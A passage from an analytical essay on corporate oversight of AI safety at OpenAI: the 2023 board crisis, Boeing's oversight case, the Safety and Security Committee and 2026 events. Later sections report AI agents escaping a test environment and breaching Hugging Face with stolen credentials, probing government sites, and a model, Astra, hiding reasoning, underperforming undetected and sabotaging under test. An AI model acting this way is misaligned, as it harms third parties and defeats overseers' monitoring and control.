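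So's experiment gives developers that use their own models to sort test results a direct reason to be careful about how they word the models' instructions. Applying the result to human managers requires a further inference, because the experiment included none.

### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

The public rarely learns which warnings failed to reach a board. OpenAI is an exception because Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued the company. At the trial in 2026, former directors testified about what they had and had not known before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

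According to Lopatto (2026), Helen Toner testified that she learned of OpenAI's November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, since she was used to the board knowing little, and she had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it do its job. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley also said Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch.

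In May 2024, after Toner first made the complaint in public, Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection. He described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview that nobody expected to take off, and said he had talked with the board about plans for releasing models. Developers had also had access to the underlying technology for months. Both accounts could be largely true if Altman discussed releases in general but never mentioned this one because he considered it minor, while his directors thought they should have been told.

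A second complaint is more serious because it concerns a false statement. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board, a staff panel that reviewed models before release. According to Courthouse News, McCauley testified that Altman told the directors this panel had reviewed three variants of a model when it had reviewed only one. If so, the directors believed a safeguard had worked when it had not, and they would have had no reason to ask further questions unless somebody checked the panel's records.

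Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety panel, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that an expert on nonprofits hired by Musk said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was responding to facts the lawyer asked him to assume.

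OpenAI's answer deals mainly with why the board dismissed Altman. In 2024 its new chair, Bret Taylor, said an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not lead to the dismissal. That is compatible with the former directors' complaint, which was about trust, but it does not settle whether Altman told them the truth about the three reviews. The trial did not settle that either, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

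Nearly everyone involved had a stake in the outcome. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman and were defending that decision. Murati now runs a rival company. Altman told the court that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Toner and McCauley gave matching accounts of the ChatGPT launch under oath, so the board as a whole probably received no specific notice of it. The claim about the three reviews rests on less public testimony, and the panel's records would be far better evidence than anyone's memory.

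The friendly-board theory fits part of Altman's behaviour. OpenAI's board in 2023 contained few of his appointees and had the power to dismiss him, so he had reason to be guarded with it. But the theory doesn't explain why he would mislead Murati, who worked for him and couldn't overrule him. If her account is right, his behaviour had less to do with how strict the board was than with how he ran the company, and friendlier directors would have done little to make him more candid.

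These complaints describe a board that management kept ignorant but had not captured by the test set out earlier, since a captured board would have gone along with this treatment instead of dismissing the chief executive. The directors still share some responsibility, because Toner said she was used to being poorly informed, and a board in that position can require written notice before any product launch.

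### Boeing and the duty of oversight

The Delaware Court of Chancery case *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* concerned what directors must do to keep themselves informed. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acting on data from a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued the directors on Boeing's behalf, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claims to go ahead.

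Most of Boeing's directors were outsiders, and many had distinguished careers. According to the complaint, though, none of the board's committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with other risks, and the full board did not regularly set aside time to discuss safety. Boeing had safety reviews and complaint channels inside management, but no rule required anyone to report the findings to the directors. Management chose when to tell the board about safety, and mostly reported good news.

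Safety was critical to an aircraft maker's business, and Zurn held that occasional reports at management's discretion were not a board-level system for overseeing it. She also found it plausible that the directors had ignored a clear warning after the first crash, when they accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe and treated the accident largely as a public-relations problem. She was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she took the shareholders' allegations as true. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and admitted no wrongdoing.

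The ruling applied a duty of oversight from a 1996 Delaware case, *Caremark*. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore the information it provides. Delaware's Supreme Court had strengthened the first of these requirements in 2019, when it let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. Like Boeing, Blue Bell had safety procedures but none at board level. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings upwards.

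OpenAI's arrangements before November 2023, as its former directors describe them, resembled Boeing's in that a staff panel reviewed safety and the directors learned about its work mainly from the chief executive. The comparison is limited because OpenAI's directors discussed safety and at times pressed for more information, no accident had occurred, and a nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue as Boeing's did.

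Even against an ordinary company, these claims are hard to win, because shareholders must show bad faith, not just negligence. Most successful claims have involved industries with detailed safety laws. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a company whose software hackers had used to break into its customers' systems, partly because the shareholders did not allege that the company had broken any law. Courts have not yet decided how the duty applies to the dangers of an AI model. A board that sets up a safety committee, receives a short report each quarter and reads it has probably complied, even if management writes the whole report.

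## How OpenAI's board lost its power in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had come to doubt Altman's candour, so they dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

### Five days

Few boards have had as much formal power as OpenAI's. Its directors ran a nonprofit, chose their own successors, and controlled the business through a subsidiary. Microsoft owned 49% of that subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but had no seat on the board. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the directors appear to have had no obligation except to the nonprofit's mission of building safe artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had told every investor that it would be wise to view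 the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The board had six members, so a majority needed four votes, which came from Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Three other directors had left earlier. If they had stayed, four votes would not have been a majority.

At about noon on Friday, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman, the board's chair, resigned from the company in protest, and three senior researchers then resigned too.

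Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI but privately pressed the directors to bring Altman back, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. Altman planned his return from his house with a communications adviser, the head of Airbnb and a team of lawyers, and repeatedly demanded that the directors who had voted against him resign. On Saturday, The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign but had let a deadline pass. At some point in these talks, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty, and one of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

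Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, after two other technology executives had reportedly refused offers. The board told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

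On Monday, some 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Another count was 745, or 97% of the staff. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of shares, many of them from staff, at an $86 billion valuation. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

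Under the settlement, Altman got his job back and accepted an investigation into his conduct, but neither he nor Brockman regained his seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined. A week later, OpenAI said that Microsoft would have an observer at board meetings.

### Why legal control was not enough

The directors could decide who ran OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work there. The company could lose nearly everything that made it valuable, including its researchers, its investors' money and the computing power that Microsoft supplied. The table sets out the dispute as a bargaining problem. Its estimates of costs and patience are inferred from what each side stood to lose.

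| Party | Threat | Cost of carrying it out | Ability to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Keep Altman out even if the company collapsed | They would lose the organisation through which they pursued the mission | Days, since each resignation weakened them |
| Staff | Leave together for Microsoft | Most of the value of their shares, and the chance to sell at the $86 billion valuation | Longer than the directors, because another employer was ready, though the share sale gave them a reason to hurry |
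| Altman | Rebuild the team elsewhere | The company he had led since 2019, though by his account he held no shares in it | Weeks or more, with a post at Microsoft available |
| Microsoft | Hire the staff | Much of the value of its 49% stake, and disruption to products that used OpenAI's models | Longest, since it could keep working with the same researchers either way |

Microsoft does not appear to have publicly threatened to cut off money or computing power. It had little need to, because the directors knew that OpenAI would struggle to attract either without most of its staff.

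A hypothetical example shows why Microsoft's offer mattered so much. Suppose the directors value the outcome at 100 if they keep control and the staff stay, 40 if they give in, and 10 if the staff go to Microsoft, where the same research would continue with no nonprofit in charge. If they believe the staff will leave with probability *p*, the expected value of standing firm is 100(1 − *p*) + 10*p*. This falls below 40 when *p* is greater than two-thirds, so the directors would then do better by giving in.

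Now suppose that Microsoft has made no offer and that employees who leave will scatter among many companies. Directors worried about the pace of AI might value that outcome at 50, because the research would slow down. Standing firm is then worth at least 50 whatever the staff do, so the directors should never give in. The remark that destroying the company could serve the mission makes sense on this assumption, but much less sense if the staff can reassemble at Microsoft within weeks. Microsoft's offer made it easier for staff to leave and made the directors' threat less useful.

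Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left. Signing carried little risk if the threat worked, and Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Not everyone who signed trusted him. Murati later testified that she had doubted his word, and she may have signed simply to hold the company together.

The board still had all its legal powers when it gave in. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could have outvoted him and kept Shear as interim chief executive.

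The directors who replaced them face the same threat. Fried and Reiter suggest that the present directors may hesitate to hold back a project because engineers could take it to another company or found their own. If so, outsiders would see no conflict, because the board would never propose a pause. The threat would be weaker if rivals had to observe the same limits, or if the staff agreed with the board. If OpenAI's own researchers considered a model dangerous, they might threaten to leave unless the directors stopped it.

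### Was this capture?

Altman's reinstatement looks like a captured decision under the test used here, though it is harder to classify than his dismissal, which was not captured. The directors reversed the dismissal although no new evidence of his candour had become public, and a board that did not depend on the staff or on Microsoft would probably have kept him out.

But the letter was new evidence about what the mission would lose if the directors refused to back down. Even directors with no ties to anyone and no wish to keep their seats could have made the calculation above and given in. Three of the four then left rather than stay and serve the people who had defeated them. Capture also implies a pattern of decisions, and this was a single one. It is more accurate to say that the board lost its practical power while its members remained fairly independent. Whether the board that replaced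 them was captured depends on its later decisions.

People who agree on these events still disagree about what they mean. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues that Altman returned because of Microsoft, a powerful investor and supplier, and a workforce the company could not replace. It takes this as a sign that OpenAI had already drifted far from its original commitments. It also describes employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders" who care more about profit than about a social mission.

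The investors' campaign and the pending share sale fit this account. Employees may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the lack of explanation or fear for their jobs, and nobody can separate these motives from the financial one. The episode is also limited evidence about safety decisions, because investors and staff restored a chief executive but are not known to have overturned a decision to stop a particular model.

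Another view is that the directors lost because they failed to prepare. According to The New Yorker, Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of messages and documents at the board's request, alleging a consistent pattern of lying by Altman, but the directors published none of them. Staff got one sentence about candour and an internal memo denying that Altman had committed any malfeasance. Toner did not fully explain the decision in public until May 2024. The directors also had no permanent successor ready, and their interim chief executive soon wanted Altman back.

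The directors had a reason for secrecy, since warning Microsoft or the senior staff would have given Altman time to organise the campaign he later ran. That reason no longer applied once they had dismissed him. If they had then persuaded even a third of the staff that the dismissal was justified, the threat to leave would have been much weaker. Microsoft's money and the demand for researchers gave staff the opportunity to leave, and the directors' silence helps explain why so many were willing to take it.

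### Candour or safety

Another interpretation is that the dispute was never about safety. The board's announcement cited only Altman's lack of candour, and Shear denied that a disagreement had caused the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale's outside review, which Taylor cited, supported this view. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that the review had also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

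The finding is narrower than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to. OpenAI released no written report of the investigation, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved in the matter disputed this. The new directors who announced the result had gained their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back.

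The testimony in Musk v. Altman is better evidence, because the witnesses spoke under oath and the other side could question them. It supports the claim that the dispute was about candour, but some of the statements at issue were about safety. If McCauley's account of the missing safety reviews is right, the directors could not trust what Altman told them about safety, so their concerns about candour and safety were largely the same. Her account does not show that they thought any particular model was too dangerous to release. Fried and Reiter believe safety was at least part of the motive, but concede that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

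On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not settle whether his claims had merit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and the jurors found that any harm to him had occurred before those dates.

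All three dates fall more than a year before the board dismissed Altman. The court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026). It also did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors or whether they were right to dismiss him. Gonzalez Rogers had removed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty a year before the trial, and she ruled that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the scope of the trial.

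The verdict had large practical effects. Musk had asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership and the reversal of its 2025 restructuring, and he got none of them. He said he would appeal.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter see the episode as a warning about mission guardians in general, who they argue may do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and employees pressure them and nothing rewards them for resisting. Guardians may do too much because investors cannot replace those who choose their own successors, and nobody can tie their pay to a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Such guardians may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they think their mission requires. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company.

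When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of 11 on which nine directors would choose their own successors. These nine were to protect the social mission and the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner because the directors opposed sales in the West Bank.

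At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the partner sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled by giving him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive for supporting its political activism, Fortune (2026) reports. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that forced out the board's chair and two other directors. The other six directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the former directors are challenging the changes in court.

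Fried and Reiter see the same two failures at OpenAI: the directors nearly wiped out the investors, and Altman kept his job while most of the directors lost theirs. Sutskever and Murati, reportedly among the leaders most concerned with safety, later left and founded competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe.

The two boards failed for different reasons, however. Ben & Jerry's directors never controlled the company's money or staff, so Unilever could work around them, though they alleged that it broke the merger agreement in doing so. OpenAI's directors had all the control the law allowed, but they lost because people could leave. Fried and Reiter call both boards "fully insulated", but OpenAI's directors were insulated only legally. In practice, their staff and one large investor defeated them in five days. The episode therefore supports the usual criticism,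 that guardians are too weak, at least as well as it supports Fried and Reiter's.

Fried and Reiter argue that Ben & Jerry's directors strayed outside the company's mission, which was supposed to be nonpartisan and had focused on matters such as sustainable farming and support for nonprofits. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, were dealing with whether they could oversee the chief executive, which was central to their job, whatever their mistakes.

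The evidence of harm is also mixed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the boycott announcement, but it had just published disappointing results. Its chief executive announced his retirement more than a year later, after a failed deal with the drug maker GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The serious danger to OpenAI's investors never materialised, and by 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion.

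Harm to the mission is harder to judge because it depends on what would have happened if the board had not dismissed Altman. He would have remained chief executive either way. Sutskever might have left anyway, because Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. The clearest loss for oversight was that directors who had been willing to confront Altman left the board.

Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail. They count only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit, and one of them, Anthropic, has had no comparable crisis. They leave out foundation-controlled companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk because those foundations depend on the companies' profits. That is reasonable, but it leaves only two failures to generalise from. One of those failures followed about 20 years without open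 conflict, during which the directors say they persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers, and he and Reiter thank Summers, a member of OpenAI's replacement board, for comments.

Fried and Reiter favour letting a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's stockholders can. *AI Governance*, from the investment firm Variant, argues nearly the opposite: a power to block a release is of little use if the company can remove the people who hold it. Fried and Reiter accept that their remedy would make guardians less able to protect the public. That change would also have left OpenAI's staff just as free to leave in 2023.

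They doubt that directors answerable to people with money at risk would have caused either crisis. That is probably true of OpenAI, where such directors would have thought harder about losing the staff and might have warned Microsoft first. But these directors would also have had a strong reason to keep a chief executive who was raising the company's value, even if they could not trust what he told them about safety.

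## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release

Six months after the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's new board set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that could only make recommendations. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and report to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Taylor chaired it, and the other directors were D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of the preparedness, safety and alignment teams. Counting Altman, six of the nine original members worked for the company whose practices they were reviewing. Nakasone joined in June.

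The committee's membership and powers changed when it finished that review in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman was no longer on the committee, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). Along with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI also promised new launch criteria, which the committee would approve.

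None of the four members worked at OpenAI. All except D'Angelo were co-opted by the measure used earlier, because they joined the board after Altman became chief executive.

### What the attorneys general obtained

When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it wanted the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists that state's conditions for accepting a revised plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with similar terms. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the change, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the two states won 20 concessions. The campaign still thought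 the outcome went against OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

Most importantly, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release. Executives therefore cannot overcome the committee's objection by showing that the model passed every test.

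A second term requires the company's directors and the committee's members to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This replaces the three-way balance that directors of a public benefit corporation must normally strike under Delaware law. It still allows some commercial arguments, because a director may sincerely believe that the mission requires a well-funded company at the front of the field.

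The agreements also limit overlap between the two boards. The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and not of the company, though he may attend all the company board's meetings. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware's wording would let a newcomer fill that seat, but California's memorandum specifies a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

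Public officials are responsible for enforcement. Disputes under California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so the memorandum gives employees and the public no right to sue. It specifies no penalty, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

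California gave the safety committee's powers less protection than the nonprofit's ownership rights. OpenAI must give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or a material cut in its rights over the company, and the state can hire experts to examine the plan at the nonprofit's expense. A material change to the committee's authority requires only "advance notice", with no minimum period and no equivalent provision for hiring experts. The state also meets regularly with senior executives and the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee, but the memorandum provides for no meetings with the safety committee.

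On paper, the committee can stop releases, but this is its only explicit power to halt anything. Its power over training is less certain. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and under the memorandum it is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. A right of approval is stronger than a right to object, because the company must tell the committee about an action before going ahead. But the memorandum leaves the details to a separate contract and does not list the actions that need approval.

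In February 2026, a scholar of nonprofit accountability criticized the new structure in The Conversation, noting that all but one of the directors then sat on both boards and doubting that they could oversee themselves. This is a serious weakness, because a director who approves a launch plan as a member of the company's board may later have to decide, as a committee member, whether the same launch is safe. The memorandum requires such directors to take annual training on their duty to the mission, but the company's own chief compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers.

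The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, whatever share of the profits it owns, so the critique is less convincing where it treats the nonprofit's 26% stake as a loss of nearly three-quarters of its control. The scholar also notes that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax return for 2024, but Delaware's announcement still describes the nonprofit's mission as including the safe development and distribution of the technology.

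### How a model reaches the committee

Staff first test a model under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A staff panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then makes a recommendation. When OpenAI introduced the framework in December 2023, the panel sent its recommendations to the executives and the board at the same time, and the board could override the executives, according to Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*.

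Under the arrangements of September 2024, the company's leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. The people who want to launch a model therefore present the evidence to the directors who can stop them. The committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams, so it can hear about problems from them too. California's memorandum requires that Kolter receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get about safety. This prevents the company's board from knowing more than he does, but it doesn't help if executives withhold information from both him and the board.

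OpenAI's public pages do not show whether the committee's role changed in 2026. In four posts about its most powerful model between 7 August and 3 September, the company described new duties for staff but did not mention the committee. No post title listed in OpenAI's *Safety* from 7 October to 9 November concerns the committee, and neither does any section heading in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Titles and headings are weak evidence either way. OpenAI would have had to tell California about a material change, but the memorandum does not require it to tell the public.

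### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information for a task. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI's first known chance to stop the agents came before the breach. Their behaviour began to develop in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone told the safety committee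 before the breach.

The committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented the incident, because nobody was proposing to release the prototype. A part-time committee cannot respond to alerts itself, but its wider authority over development practices could have helped if directors had already required stronger isolation for such tests, or required staff to stop a run after this kind of alert.

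In a post dated 21 July and later updated, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The directors therefore knew about the breach within weeks at most. The statement is also the clearest public evidence that the committee worked on that summer's events, though "oversight" could mean anything from detailed questioning to a single briefing.

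Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. That week included many of the main events but not the decision of 27 June, so OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to judge the human decision that mattered most to oversight. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the alert in its own technical report.

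### The August pauses and the release of Astra

Right after the incident, OpenAI suspended some of its research computing. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported another problem. Tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

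OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said the new security standards had caused great cost and delays, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

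OpenAI also gave employees a clearer duty to stop dangerous activity. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This gives the power to stop a run to people who can act in time. If the rule had applied on 27 June, the staff on call might have had to stop the evaluation.

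On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president, explained the finding to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release at this level, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI began the release on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

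OpenAI had evidence in favour of release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, while Astra did so in none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra could control its written reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI said these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol overall. However, monitoring was one of the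 three main safeguards the company was relying on.

Independent directors could have either approved this release or asked for more time, so the approval is weak evidence of capture. The committee would have shown more independence by asking for outside confirmation of the results, or for a delay until researchers understood the loss of monitorability. It may have done so in private.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

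OpenAI stopped work again in September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI continued to publish safety documents for other models in the series, including GPT-6.1 Terra in late October.

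A strong safety committee exists to make decisions like shelving a flagship model. But executives might also have shelved an unreliable product for commercial reasons, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

| Decision | Who decided | When the committee knew | Did it overrule anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the evaluation continue, 27 June | Staff on call | Unclear | Unclear |
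| Pause and restart training, July and August | OpenAI, without naming individuals | Probably by late July for the incident; unclear for the pauses | No public sign |
| Release Astra, 3 September | OpenAI, without naming individuals | Unclear, though its procedures call for a briefing | No public sign |
| Pause training again, September | OpenAI; individuals unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | OpenAI; individuals unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

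In its posts of August and early September, OpenAI describes these decisions as things that "we" concluded, paused or restarted. "We" could mean executives, the Safety Advisory Group, the committee or all of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee gave permission, received a report afterwards or had insisted on the pause.

### Christiano joins the committee

Christiano announced his appointment on 9 September, six days after Astra's release began, so he cannot have voted on that release as a director. He was on the committee by the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but no public evidence links his appointment to that decision.

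Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. That satisfies Delaware's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. If California meant a director already in place in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the others had to leave the company's board by late October 2026. It is not clear how OpenAI and the state interpreted the term. If all four members from 2024 are still on the committee, and three of them still serve on both boards, company directors hold three of its five seats.

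Raj describes Christiano as a technology adviser to the US government. That role could create conflicts because OpenAI has promised to let government agencies test its most capable models, and Christiano might have to recuse himself from some decisions about that testing. Neither his statement nor Raj's article mentions any recusals. Christiano also worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and he does not say in his statement whether he still has a financial interest in the company. Past employment alone would not make him dependent on management, but owning shares could affect his independence.

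Christiano worries most about a danger that arises before release. He thinks that AI systems could soon do AI research without people, and that each improvement would then produce better automated researchers. He argues that within six months of full automation, the field could make more progress in algorithms than in nearly a decade, and companies might lose control of the result. He wants developers to slow down when necessary. A committee that could halt only releases could not prevent that loss of control, because the systems could do all that work inside the company. The unpublished details of the right of OpenAI's committee to approve development therefore matter a great deal.

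### Three dismissals and a letter

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation and had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to arrange commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable. Wang helped lead the team that builds structured arguments that a system is safe.

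On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They argued that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, to stop developments that would make models still harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for dealing with outside safety groups.

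They also denied several accusations they believed were circulating. They wrote that none of them had given a news outlet information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. According to their account, Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruitment, asked staff to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message. They had also heard rumours about a shared "board-level memo", which they said the company had never raised with them.

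The three researchers said on social media why they thought OpenAI had fired them. Korbak said managers told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believed he was really fired for raising concerns about monitorability. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

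OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. Each side has an interest in having its account believed, and outsiders cannot judge between the two because the research leaders did not describe the violations.

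The committee does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. It may have replied privately, and directors often avoid commenting on individual dismissals for legal reasons. But the public reply came from the managers whose decision the letter questioned. The committee could have asked to see the investigation file, or appointed a lawyer who did not work for management to review it, and said publicly only that it had done so.

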